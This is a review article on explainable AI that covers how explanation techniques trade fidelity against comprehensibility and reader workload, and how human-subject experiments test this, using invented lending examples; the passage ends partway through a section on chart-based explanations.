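# Trade-offs between AI explanation techniques in human-subject experiments: fidelity, comprehensibility and user performance

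## What is being explained, and how experiments test it

Explainable AI research tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by them. An explanation is information that a person receives about how or why a system produced an output. It should be true to what the system does (fidelity), people should be able to understand it (comprehensibility), and it should help them with their task, such as deciding whether to follow the system's advice. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) define explainability as requiring the first two qualities, accuracy and ease of understanding. Researchers run experiments on people to find out whether the qualities go together in practice.

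### Models that people can read and models that they cannot

A predictive model uses known facts about a case to guess an unknown fact, following a rule that a computer has worked out from past cases. The known facts are the model's features and the guess is its output. For example, an invented bank's model has four features: income, existing debt, payments missed in the past year, and years in the current job. The output is the probability that an applicant will default, and the bank refuses anyone above 20%. Dana earns £30,000, owes £12,000, has missed two payments and has held the same job for five years. The model estimates Dana's risk at 30%, so the bank refuses the loan. Lending is a suitable example because US law already requires lenders to state why they denied a loan, as Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) point out in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*.

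Some models need no separate explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes one that predicts whether a person will be arrested again. The entire model is three if-then rules about age and number of past crimes. A person can't read a large neural network this way, so developers apply a second procedure after training to produce a post-hoc explanation. This procedure often produces a surrogate model, which is a simpler model that imitates the complex one.

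Rudin objects that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the complex model perfectly, the bank could use the explanation instead of the model. A surrogate that agrees with the model on 90% of cases misdescribes it on the other 10%. Even a surrogate that agrees on every case may rely on different features. For instance, it might reproduce a crime model's predictions from race when the model uses only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She concludes that high-stakes decisions call for readable models, and she denies that these are usually less accurate. Her case is strongest for tables of meaningful features like Dana's. She grants that deep learning brings large gains for images, though she thinks designers can make those models somewhat readable too.

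Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as Dana's refusal, and a global explanation covers the whole model's behaviour. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, match the type of explanation to the reader: a refused applicant wants to know what to change, a loan officer wants to check one recommendation, and a bank executive wants to know whether the model is reasonable overall. Local fidelity does not guarantee global fidelity, because income, for example, may strongly affect the model's output for applicants similar to Dana and hardly affect it for those who earn three times as much.

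### One refusal, six explanations

All the explanations below are invented, and all concern Dana's refusal. For the heatmap, suppose that the model also reads a scanned bank statement.

| Technique | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Weights | Starting risk 15%. Income: +12 points. Missed payments: +6. Debt: +2. Five years in one job: −5. |
| If-then rule | If an applicant earns under £40,000 and has missed two or more payments, the model's output is almost always "refuse". |
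| Similar past case | A past customer with an income of £31,000, two missed payments and £11,000 of debt took out a loan and defaulted. |
| Counterfactual | Had your income been £45,000 and all else the same, the bank would have granted the loan. |
| Heatmap | Shading on the bank statement, darkest over the two missed payments. |
| Written reasons | "Two recent missed payments suggest that you would struggle with another monthly repayment." |

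The best-known way to get weights is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. The program makes many altered copies of the application, collects the bank model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, with the copies closest to the original counting most. Formally, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

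where *f* is the bank's model and π measures closeness to Dana's case. L is the mismatch between *f* and *g* in that neighbourhood: the squared gap between their outputs on each copy, multiplied by the copy's closeness, and added up. Ω is the complexity of *g*, for example the number of features with a weight. Both terms are costs, so a weight that makes the imitation slightly better may still not earn its place.

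Anchor, a related method, produces rules. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe each rule as a list of conditions under which the model will, with high probability, give the same output as in the original case. An applicant who does not meet the conditions cannot use them to predict the model's output.

Similar cases can be found after a model has produced its output, or they can determine that output. In the toolkit that Arya and colleagues built, a program searches the data after the prediction for customers who resemble the applicant. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes a demonstration in which a loan officer sees these customers with their repayment records. In the prototype model that Hase and Bansal tested, the similar case determines the output, because the model puts each new case in the class of the closest stored example.

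*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduced counterfactuals in their current form, using the same two incomes, £30,000 and £45,000. It defines a counterfactual as a statement of the values certain features had and the other values that would have produced a different score, with everything else unchanged. Ideally the change is the smallest that changes the score, which gives the "closest possible world". One refusal has many counterfactuals. For example, Dana might also have got the loan with an income of £36,000 and no missed payments. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several, since the applicant may be unable to make the smallest change.

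A heatmap marks the parts of an image or text that influenced the output, but not what the model did with them. Rudin gives two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

Written reasons may come from a model trained on explanations that loan officers wrote, or from a language model that writes them freely. They are the easiest explanations to read but also the hardest to check. The sentence in the table sounds right, but according to the weights in the same table, income counted twice as much as the missed payments. Researchers use the term "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation seems, whether or not it accurately describes the model.

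### Isolating the effect of an explanation

Most papers on AI explanation methods don't test them on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128 (0.7%) tested explanations on people. The true share is probably higher, because they looked for signs of human testing only in titles and abstracts. They cite an earlier survey of 300 conference papers, one in five of which involved users.

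In a controlled experiment, researchers decide at random which participants receive which explanation. Chance then spreads numeracy, patience and knowledge of lending roughly evenly over the groups, so that a large difference in their scores points to the explanation. In a between-participants design each person sees one condition only. Binns and colleagues divided 325 people into five groups of 65. Four groups read automated decisions with one style of explanation each, and the fifth read the decisions alone. In a within-participants design everyone passes through all the conditions. For their second experiment the same researchers recruited 65 people, who read about an applicant turned down by four lenders or insurers, each with its own style of explanation, in random order. (The outcome in both was how just the decisions seemed, not how well anyone performed.)

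The within-participants design needs fewer people, because each person serves as their own comparison. However, what participants learn under one condition carries over to the next, and seeing four styles side by side invites comparisons that a real applicant would never make. Rong, Leemann and colleagues reviewed 97 user studies in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022). Slightly more than 55% were between-participants, around 30% were within-participants, and the rest mixed the two.

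What the comparison group sees matters as much as how people are assigned to it. Participants may work alone (the no-AI condition) or see the system's output without an explanation (the prediction-only condition). *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes an experiment with both. Researchers measured how people played a small StarCraft II game alone, then with an AI helper, then with the helper after receiving an explanation of it. Because players improve with practice, a sequence like this also needs a group that practises just as long but gets no explanation.

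Suppose that loan officers working alone judge 65% of applications correctly, and that officers who see the model's output with an explanation judge 76% correctly. The explanation seems to be worth 11 points. Now add a prediction-only group. If it scores 78%, the model's output was worth 13 points and the explanation cost 2. If it scores 70%, the output was worth 5 points and the explanation added 6. The first two groups have the same scores in both cases, so no analysis of those two groups, however clever, can tell a harmful explanation from a helpful one. In symbols, with S for the average score:

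S(explanation) − S(alone) = [S(prediction only) − S(alone)] + [S(explanation) − S(prediction only)]

A study without the prediction-only condition measures the left side but cannot split it. The last bracket is the behavioural value of an explanation, as defined in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025), and it can be negative. It differs from complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. If the model alone were right 80% of the time, none of these groups would have achieved complementary performance.

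### Three kinds of task

In forward simulation, participants predict what the model will output for a given input. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed this test in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* and specify that the correct answer is the model's output, even when the model is wrong. If the model refuses Dana a loan, a participant who predicted "refuse" is correct even if Dana would have repaid it in full.

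Participants can do well on this test without understanding the model. Some explanations contain the output, so participants can copy it. If the model is usually right, they can ignore it and guess the correct answer. Hase and Bansal therefore kept the explained examples separate from the test cases, balanced the cases on which the model was right and wrong, and required an answer to every one. Their participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, predicted its output for new cases, reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted again. The first round serves as a prediction-only condition. However, everyone saw the examples twice, so part of any gain could come from seeing them again.

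Counterfactual simulation tests whether people understand how changes to an input affect a model's output. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, participants see an input, the output and an explanation, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Hase and Bansal instead showed participants an edited input and asked them to predict the new output, which is easier to do on a large scale. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) used a task about the preferences of imaginary aliens, in which participants judged whether changing one observation would change a recommendation. Because participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens, their answers had to come from the explanation.

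The same test works for language models. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), people read a model's answer and its stated reasons, then judge whether these imply an answer to a new question. The score is the share of implied answers that match the model's actual answers. The protocol of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) collects each prediction twice, first without the explanation and then with it.

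In a decision task, participants use the AI's help to find the correct answer. In a loan task, the correct answer is whether the applicant would repay. Nobody learns this about applicants the bank refused, so experimenters need past cases with known outcomes. A participant who copies a wrong output from the AI is marked wrong. This error is overreliance, and forward simulation cannot reveal it because copying the AI's output counts as correct in that task. Participants in decision tasks range from doctors making diagnoses to members of the public working on simplified versions. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of more than 100 papers, found that the field needed common frameworks before its studies could build on each other.

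### The argument under test

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) sets out, as a hypothesis, the usual reason for expecting explanations to improve decisions: good explanations give users a good mental model (their own picture of how the system works), which leads to appropriate trust and good performance. With the reader's effort included, this argument has three premises.

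1. A truer and fuller explanation gives people a better mental model.
2. People can take in such an explanation at an acceptable cost in time and effort.
3. A better mental model lets people tell the system's good outputs from its bad ones.

Therefore truer and fuller explanations improve decisions.

The first premise makes intuitive sense. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good mental model helps a user predict a system and know its limits, and it is hard to see how false information about the system would help more than true information. But the first two premises are in tension, because each added weight or rule makes an explanation both fuller and longer. Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that anyone could make sense of a prediction from hundreds of weights, even if the weights were accurate.

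The third premise is the least secure, because a person can know how a model produced an output without knowing whether the output is correct. A loan officer may know exactly how much Dana's low income counted against her in the model and still not know whether that is fair to someone with five years in the same job. Fok (2023) argues instead, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues think this is too narrow. A plain warning that the model is unreliable doesn't help the officer verify its answer about Dana, but it could prompt her to rely more on knowledge that she has and the model lacks.

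Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from the features and the output can't help an ideally rational decision-maker who already has both, because it contains no new information about the case. This ideal decision-maker knows how features, outputs and true outcomes are related across all cases, which no loan officer does. Explanations can still help real people, but only by making up for what people fail to extract on their own, and only an experiment can show how much they help.

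Researchers have tested each premise separately, mostly in different studies with different participants. Rong and colleagues sort the 97 studies they reviewed by what the experimenters measured, with separate categories for understanding, usability (which includes workload, the effort an explanation requires) and joint performance with the AI. Few experimenters have varied fidelity, or how true an explanation is to the AI it describes. Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 comparative studies from 2015 to 2019 in *Should We Trust (X)AI?* and found two that manipulated fidelity.

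## Fidelity: how closely an explanation matches the model

An experimenter who wants to vary fidelity first needs a way to measure it. Surrogates are the easiest explanations to measure because they produce outputs of their own. Researchers can run the model *f* and the surrogate *g* on the same cases and count how often they agree:

fidelity = (number of cases where g(x) = f(x)) ÷ (number of cases)

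Exact agreement is too strict when the outputs are probabilities, since 30% and 29% would count as a mismatch, so researchers average the gap between the outputs instead. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of mathematical definitions, covers both measures with one formula, the average of L(f(x), g(x)), where L can be any measure of mismatch.

LIME's closeness-weighted mismatch is a local measure of the same kind, and a lower total means higher fidelity:

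L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here *z* stands for each altered copy of Dana's application, and π(z) falls from 1 towards 0 as the copy becomes less like the original. Suppose the surrogate is off by 10 percentage points on a close copy with π = 0.9, and by 30 points on a distant copy with π = 0.05. The close copy adds 0.9 × 10² = 90 to the total, and the distant one adds 0.05 × 30² = 45. The formula that Ribeiro and colleagues use for π leaves the width of the neighbourhood open, and widening it can turn a good score for the same surrogate into a poor one.

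A low total doesn't guarantee that the surrogate matches the model on Dana's case. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019) points out that LIME does not check whether the surrogate puts the explained case in the right class. The bank refuses anyone above 20%. If the surrogate gives Dana 18%, its sum implies that she would get the loan, even though the bank refused her, and any counterfactual worked out from that sum would be false.

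### Fidelity, accuracy and plausibility

Fidelity measures how closely an explanation matches the model, whereas accuracy measures how closely predictions match actual outcomes. If a model is right about 80% of applicants and a surrogate agrees with it on 90%, the surrogate is right about between 70% and 90% of applicants, depending on whether it disagrees with the model's correct predictions or its mistakes. A surrogate that corrected the model's mistakes would predict better than the model, but it would misdescribe the model in the cases where a loan officer most needs to know what the model does.

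Plausibility is separate from fidelity, since a convincing reason may have played no part in the model's output. Subhash and colleagues argue that plausibility should not count as a property of explanations at all. If an explanation seems implausible, either it misdescribes the model and so lacks fidelity, or the model relies on something odd, which the reader needs to know.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, show that explanations can become more plausible with little change in the model's behaviour. They placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually appeared with one type of garment. Then they penalised image models during training for heatmaps that highlighted areas outside the garment. The share of importance on the garment rose by up to 14 percentage points on average,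 but accuracy on pictures where the shortcut no longer helped rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures altered to separate the garment from its background raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Neither improvement reliably brought higher fidelity. A heatmap that highlights the right object is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on that object.

### Nothing but the truth, and the whole truth

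An explanation's fidelity depends on its soundness, meaning whether everything in it is true of the model, and its completeness, meaning how much of the model's reasoning it describes. This distinction comes from *Too much, too little, or just right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), which tested explanations that differed on both. According to a summary of the project in the grant database Grantome, false statements in explanations usually result from oversimplification.

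The explanation "Your income counted against you" is sound, but it leaves out Dana's missed payments. A list of all four features with the wrong weights covers more of the model but is unsound. Which fault does more harm depends on the reader. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions. The applicant will act on whatever the explanation lists, so every listed feature must affect the output. The scientist can rule out a few false leads but can't recover an interaction that the explanation omits.

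(The vocabulary isn't settled. Some authors use "completeness" for fidelity as a whole, and others for the requirement that a set of weights add up exactly to the change in the model's output.)

### Eight kinds of applicant

A small example shows how simplifying an explanation can reduce its fidelity. Suppose a second bank awards points for three yes/no features: 3 points for an income above £40,000 (*a*), 2 for no missed payments (*b*) and 1 for at least three years in the current job (*c*). The score is 3*a* + 2*b* + *c*, and the model approves applicants who score 4 or more. The three features give eight kinds of applicant. The table compares the model's decisions with four rules that might serve as explanations, each of which ends "otherwise refuse". A tick means the rule gives the same decision as the model.

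| Features present | Points | Model | Approve if a | Approve if a and b | Approve if a or (b and c) | Approve if a and (b or c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | refuse | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| c | 1 | refuse | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| b | 2 | refuse | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| b, c | 3 | refuse | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| a | 3 | refuse | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| a, c | 4 | approve | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| a, b | 5 | approve | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
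| a, b, c | 6 | approve | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| **Agreement** | | | **7 of 8** | **7 of 8** | **6 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

The simplified rule "approve if a" gets one case wrong, the well-paid applicant with missed payments and a new job. Simplifying a model usually loses some fidelity in this way. "Approve if a and b" corrects that case but gets another wrong, so the extra condition doesn't improve fidelity. "Approve if a or (b and c)" mentions every feature but matches the model less closely than "approve if a". "Approve if a and (b or c)" matches the model in every case, although it leaves out all the points.

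The rule is exact only about the model's decisions. It doesn't show that a clean payment record counts twice as much as a steady job. If the bank raised the pass mark to 5, the exact rule would become "approve if a and b", and a reader couldn't have predicted that from the old rule.

The scores also give all eight kinds of applicant equal weight. Suppose that 40 of every 100 real applicants have only *a* and 5 have only *a* and *c*. "Approve if a" would then agree with the model for 60% of applicants and "approve if a and b" for 95%, although the two rules tied in the table.

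An explanation's soundness depends on how the reader interprets the cases it doesn't cover. The rule "if *a* and *b*, the model approves" is always true, but it is incomplete because it leaves out the applicant with *a* and *c*, whom the model also approves. Adding "otherwise, it refuses" would make the rule false for that applicant. A reader who assumes that the stated conditions are the only ones will infer the "otherwise" even if it isn't stated.

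### Putting a price on complexity

LIME's objective, mismatch plus complexity (L + Ω), turns this choice into a calculation. Subhash and colleagues write it as L + λΩ, which makes the exchange rate between the two visible. In the bank example, let L be the number of cases that a rule gets wrong and Ω the number of features it mentions. The total costs are:

- "refuse everyone": 3
- "approve if a": 1 + λ
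- "approve if a and b": 1 + 2λ
- "approve if a and (b or c)": 3λ

λ is the number of misdescribed cases worth accepting to spare the reader one feature. If λ is below 0.5, the exact rule is the best explanation. Between 0.5 and 2, the best is "approve if a". Above 2, it is "refuse everyone", which mentions no features and misdescribes all three kinds of approved applicant. "Approve if a and b" is never the best for any positive λ. The calculation is only as good as the value used for λ, which depends on readers and can't be determined from the model.

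In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the complexity penalty with a limit of K features per explanation. With K = 2, "approve if a" and "approve if a and b" tie because both are within the limit, so the program doesn't favor the shorter one. The researchers kept K constant, but noted that it could be as large as the user can handle and that machine-learning practitioners can read some kinds of explanation that laypeople can't.

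Counting features assumes that every feature takes the same effort to read, for every reader. One alternative measures how evenly importance is spread across the features. Complexity is then −Σ p ln p, where p is each feature's share of the total weight. Two features with equal shares score 0.69, while a 90/10 split scores 0.33 because one feature dominates. A simple count gives 2 in both cases. Subhash and colleagues describe the formula as convenient to compute but doubt that it necessarily matches what people find complex.

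Explanations made of pictures raise the same problem. In *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, Schneider and Vlachos (2022) use a program that redraws an image from the information a classifier's inner layer has kept. They train it to minimise (1 − α) × (difference from the original image) + α × (the classifier's error on the redrawn image). Raising α makes the pictures reflect the classifier more closely, but they may look strange rather than familiar.

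Sometimes an explanation can't match the model, however complex it is, because the features it uses can't represent what the model relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME explains an image by listing the patches that mattered, and no list of patches, however long, can show that the model responded to the sepia tone of the whole picture.

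### Showing the evidence, or using less of it

With explanations by example, the trade-off also involves the quality of the model's predictions. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) takes a trained neural network's internal representation of each text and passes it to a simple model, which makes predictions from stored training examples, for instance by a vote among the most similar ones. The examples used for a prediction are its explanation. If the model uses *n* examples and the reader sees *m* of them, the designer has three options.

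Suppose that the first bank's model predicts by a vote among the 50 most similar past customers. Showing Dana all 50 keeps the accuracy of a large vote and describes the vote fully, but few people would read 50 records. Showing her only 5 of the 50 is simple and keeps the accuracy, but is less faithful. If the model used only 5 customers, showing her all of them would be simple and faithful, but the predictions might be worse. Su and colleagues warn that the majority in a subset can differ from that of the full vote. If 30 of the 50 defaulted but 3 of the nearest 5 repaid, Dana would see a refusal justified by customers who mostly repaid.

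The last option may sacrifice little performance. Su and colleagues found relatively small differences in performance across the narrow range of *n* they tried. On two language tasks, only between 12% and 27% of the comparisons between their simple models and the original networks showed a statistically significant difference, and some of those favoured the simple model. But the examples are faithful only to the simple model that votes, which can disagree with the network it came from. They also don't show why the network's representation placed these customers close to Dana, which may be what she would most like to dispute.

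### When the model is its own explanation

Rudin would avoid the trade-off between fidelity and comprehensibility by using a model that people can read, because such a model is its own explanation and always matches itself. She calls the supposed conflict between accuracy and readability a myth. Her example of blind belief in it is a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The chart's axes have no units, and it is not based on data. She contrasts it with the case of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs but is no more accurate than a three-rule model based on age and past crimes.

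Her best argument comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Readable models helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were produced. Correcting these improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm did, an advantage that benchmarks on fixed datasets don't measure.

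*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) cites several studies in which simple models matched complex ones, but only "in some domains". Su and colleagues built their hybrid because classic readable models tend to do worse than neural networks on text. Readable models also become harder to follow as they grow. A set of 5,000 rules is harder to follow than a set of five, even though each is a perfectly faithful explanation of itself. Rudin herself sees a commercial obstacle to readable models, since a company that charges for each prediction has little to gain from a model that anyone could copy onto a card.

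Rudin's claim that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere is too strong for local explanations. At the second bank, an applicant without *a* can score at most 3, so "the model refuses everyone who earns £40,000 or less" is true without exception. This statement fully explains Dana's refusal, but it could not replace the model because it doesn't predict the decision for people who earn more. Rudin's dilemma, that a perfect explanation makes the model redundant, applies only to explanations that cover every case. Her worry about undetected errors remains for neural networks, because people usually can't confirm such a statement about them by checking eight rows.

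### Why measures of fidelity disagree

Weights and highlighted features don't produce outputs that researchers can compare with the model's, so researchers change the input and observe how the model responds. Two common tests use the features identified in the explanation. To test sufficiency, researchers keep only those features and check whether the model's output stays the same. To test comprehensiveness, they remove those features and measure how far the output falls.

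Suppose a third bank approves anyone with a high income and a steady job, and also anyone with a guarantor and large savings. Omar meets all four conditions. One explanation of his approval lists his income and job, and another lists his income and guarantor.

| Explanation of Omar's approval | Only these features remain | These features are removed |
|---|---|---|
| Income and job | approved | still approved, through guarantor and savings |
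| Income and guarantor | refused | refused, because neither route is complete |

The income-and-job explanation is perfect on sufficiency and the other explanation fails, but the other ranks higher on comprehensiveness. Neither test contains an error, and all the named features contribute to approval.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that this problem is general. They add a third test, explanation infidelity, which compares the change in the model's output predicted by a set of weights with the actual change. Any two of the three tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that better measurement would not remove the conflict, because "faithful" does not specify what the explanation claims. A list of features can mean "these were enough" or "the decision depended on these",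 and the tests have no single fact to measure until someone chooses between these meanings.

The choice affects the reasons people are given when they are refused credit. Shanklin and colleagues examine a method that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing those reasons. It compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant and divides the difference in score among the factors, averaging over every order in which the factors could change. In one invented case, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally, so a letter with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. However, correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the full 4. If the figure for credit use was wrong,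 the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would correct this letter but introduce errors into others. When two faults are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would be ranked as a cause.

Explanation methods "remove" a feature in different ways. Of the 26 methods compared in *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), some substitute a neutral value, others average over many possible values, and others train a new model without the feature. For Dana's missed payments, the neutral value might be zero or the average customer's number, and the two would give her missed payments different importance. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the explanation's purpose can sometimes determine which comparison to use. A refusal letter should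 explain why the applicant fell short, so it should compare the applicant with someone who only just qualified. The illustration in the Wells Fargo proposal used a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

Their analysis covers weights and selected features, and they did not test it on people. But it affects how to read experiments that claim to vary fidelity. Two teams may both compare "high" with "low" fidelity even though one changed how often a surrogate agrees with the model and the other removed true factors from a list. If only one team finds an effect, the results need not conflict. The measure also has to suit the participants' task. People could use the income-and-job explanation to correctly predict approval for a new applicant who has only those two things, but they would probably predict incorrectly what would happen to Omar if he lost both.

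Deleting conditions to lower fidelity also shortens the explanation, so any change in performance could come from either. An experimenter can separate the two effects using the second bank's rules. "Approve if a" and "approve if a and b" differ in length but have equal fidelity across the eight cases. "Approve if a and (b or c)" and "approve if a or (b and c)" use the same words and are equally long, but the first matches the model in all eight cases and the second in six.

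## Comprehensibility and workload: what an explanation costs its reader

The rule "approve if *a* and (*b* or *c*)" describes the second bank's decisions exactly, but a loan officer still has to apply it. If she needs a minute for each applicant, or gets one in four wrong, the rule's fidelity is of little use to her. Comprehensibility is how well and how easily people grasp an explanation. It is judged by what they can do after reading the explanation, such as predict an output or work out what would change it. Workload is the effort and time this takes.

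Size is a poor substitute for comprehensibility because it measures the explanation rather than the reader's understanding of it. An officer may find the right row in a long table faster than she can work out a two-line formula. Feeling that she understands is also a poor guide to whether she does. If she misreads the rule as "(*a* and *b*) or *c*", it may seem perfectly clear to her, but she will wrongly predict that the model approves an applicant who has only a steady job. People can also like an explanation because it seems thorough, even if they can't use it.

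### What each measure misses

Accuracy in forward simulation is the most direct measure of comprehensibility, but it doesn't show how much time or effort a reader needs. Two officers can both predict 95% of the model's outputs even if one takes ten seconds per applicant and the other takes two minutes. Accuracy also stops being informative when nearly everyone answers correctly.

Response time shows the difference between the two officers, but not how they spent the time. Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, notes that people may take longer because they are working to understand an explanation, and may answer quickly because they relied on it too readily. Researchers often analyse only the times of correct answers, which leaves out readers who answered wrongly because they couldn't follow the explanation.

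Researchers use questionnaires to measure how hard people felt they worked. The best known is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which covers mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. Other researchers use a single nine-point scale of mental effort. People usually fill these in after the task, so the ratings depend on memory as well as on what each person counts as hard.

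Researchers can measure effort during a task by adding a second one. In the detection response task, widely used to study distracted drivers, a small motor buzzes against the participant's skin every three to five seconds, and the participant presses a button. The more attention the main task takes, the slower the participant responds. Reaction times can't show whether that attention was useful. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, used the method on people reading computer code and point out that a high load can also mean that people are engaged and will remember more.

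### More lines, more concepts, more repetition

To find out what makes an explanation hard to use, an experimenter has to vary its complexity and keep everything else the same. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) did this in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, using imaginary systems that recommend meals or medicines to aliens. They wrote the explanations by hand, so the versions did not differ in fidelity to a real model. In the verification task, participants saw an explanation, some observations about the alien and a recommendation, and judged whether the recommendation followed from the other two, which it did half the time.

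Each explanation was a decision set, a list of lines that each pair a condition with an outcome. The reader looks for the line that applies. Some lines define a new concept that later lines use, as in this example adapted from the study:

- If the alien is coughing or checking the news, it is windy.
- If it is windy and the weekend, the alien wants fruit and grains.

The same information fits on one line if the concept stays implicit: "If it is the weekend and the alien is coughing or checking the news, the alien wants fruit and grains."

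The researchers ran three experiments, each once with meals and once with medicines. The first varied the explanation's length (2, 6 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each outcome). The second varied the number of new concepts from 1 to 5 and either defined them on separate lines or left them implicit. The third varied how many times the relevant conditions appeared in the list, also from 1 to 5. They recruited 600 people, 100 for each version of each experiment, and analysed the 452 who did well enough on the practice questions.

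In the follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, participants also did forward simulation, in which they chose a meal that would satisfy the alien, and the counterfactual task described earlier. The researchers recruited 450 people and analysed responses from 191. The table gives the estimated change in response time for correct answers. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

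| Change to the explanation | Meals | Medicines | Follow-up, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 s | +3.3 s | +1.0 s* |
| One more term in the outcomes | +1.3 s* | +1.7 s* | +1.6 s* |
| One more new concept | +8.4 s | +4.6 s | +5.9 s |
| Concepts left implicit, not defined separately | −15.3 s | −11.8 s | −7.9 s |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +2.4 s | +2.1 s* | +0.9 s* |

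By these estimates, going from 2 lines to 10 added about half a minute per question in the first study. Accuracy hardly changed. With medicines, it fell slightly as the list grew longer and rose slightly as the number of new concepts grew, and no other effect on accuracy was significant after the correction. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that harder explanations sometimes push people into slower, more careful thinking. The design also made an effect on accuracy hard to find. Participants knew that accuracy mattered more than speed, and the practice questions had already screened out the people most likely to make mistakes. In the follow-up, the analysis excluded more than half of those recruited, so its results describe people who can already read a decision set.

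Satisfaction fell along with speed as explanations got longer. Each extra line lowered satisfaction by a little under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, so a ten-line explanation was about 1.4 points less satisfying than a two-line one.

Separate definitions slowed people down by more than an extra line would account for. One likely reason is that the reader has to find two lines and connect them. The researchers had expected definitions to save time, because a name like "windy" shortens every line that uses it. But every question involved a new alien with new preferences, so readers had little chance to benefit from learning the names. A loan officer who sees the term "poor payment record" fifty times a day learns it once and then reads shorter rules, so the finding applies best to people who see a single explanation, such as refused applicants.

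These results suggest that a program that chooses explanations could improve the complexity penalty Ω by weighting each element by the time it adds for readers, rather than counting features. A new concept added more time than a new line, and a repeated condition added less. However, these times come from readers who mostly answered correctly, so they can't show how complex an explanation must be before people misunderstand it.

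Comprehensibility also depends on what people want to know. In the follow-up, participants took 14 to 20 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than forward simulation questions, with explanations of the same logical structure. In two of the experiments, the odds of a correct answer were about half those for simulation, and in the third they were less than a fifth. The counterfactual question always came last in each set of three, when practice should have made it easier. An explanation may therefore let an officer predict the bank's decision about Dana without making it clear to Dana what to change.

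### Counting the bends in a curve

Models that work with numbers often come with charts instead of rules. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) tried to calculate how much effort a chart takes to read. They started with generalized additive models (GAMs), which have a separate curve for each feature. To estimate the price of a house, the reader finds the height of each curve at the house's value for that feature, such as its number of rooms, and adds the heights. A GAM is its own explanation, so simplifying its curves changes the model and makes its predictions less accurate, rather than lowering the explanation's fidelity.

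The unit of effort is the visual chunk, a stretch of curve between two turning points. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has two turning points and three chunks. Features with a simple proportional effect can appear as a straight-line graph or as a bar that shows a multiplier. The total load is then

load ∝ chunks in the curves + α × straight-line graphs + β × bars

where α and β set the cost of a straight line and a bar relative to a chunk. To estimate them, the researchers timed 305 people as each studied one of 27 charts in order to remember it. On the logarithm of reading time, each chunk added 0.039, each straight-line graph 0.071 and each bar 0.048. Bars were therefore quicker to read than straight-line graphs.

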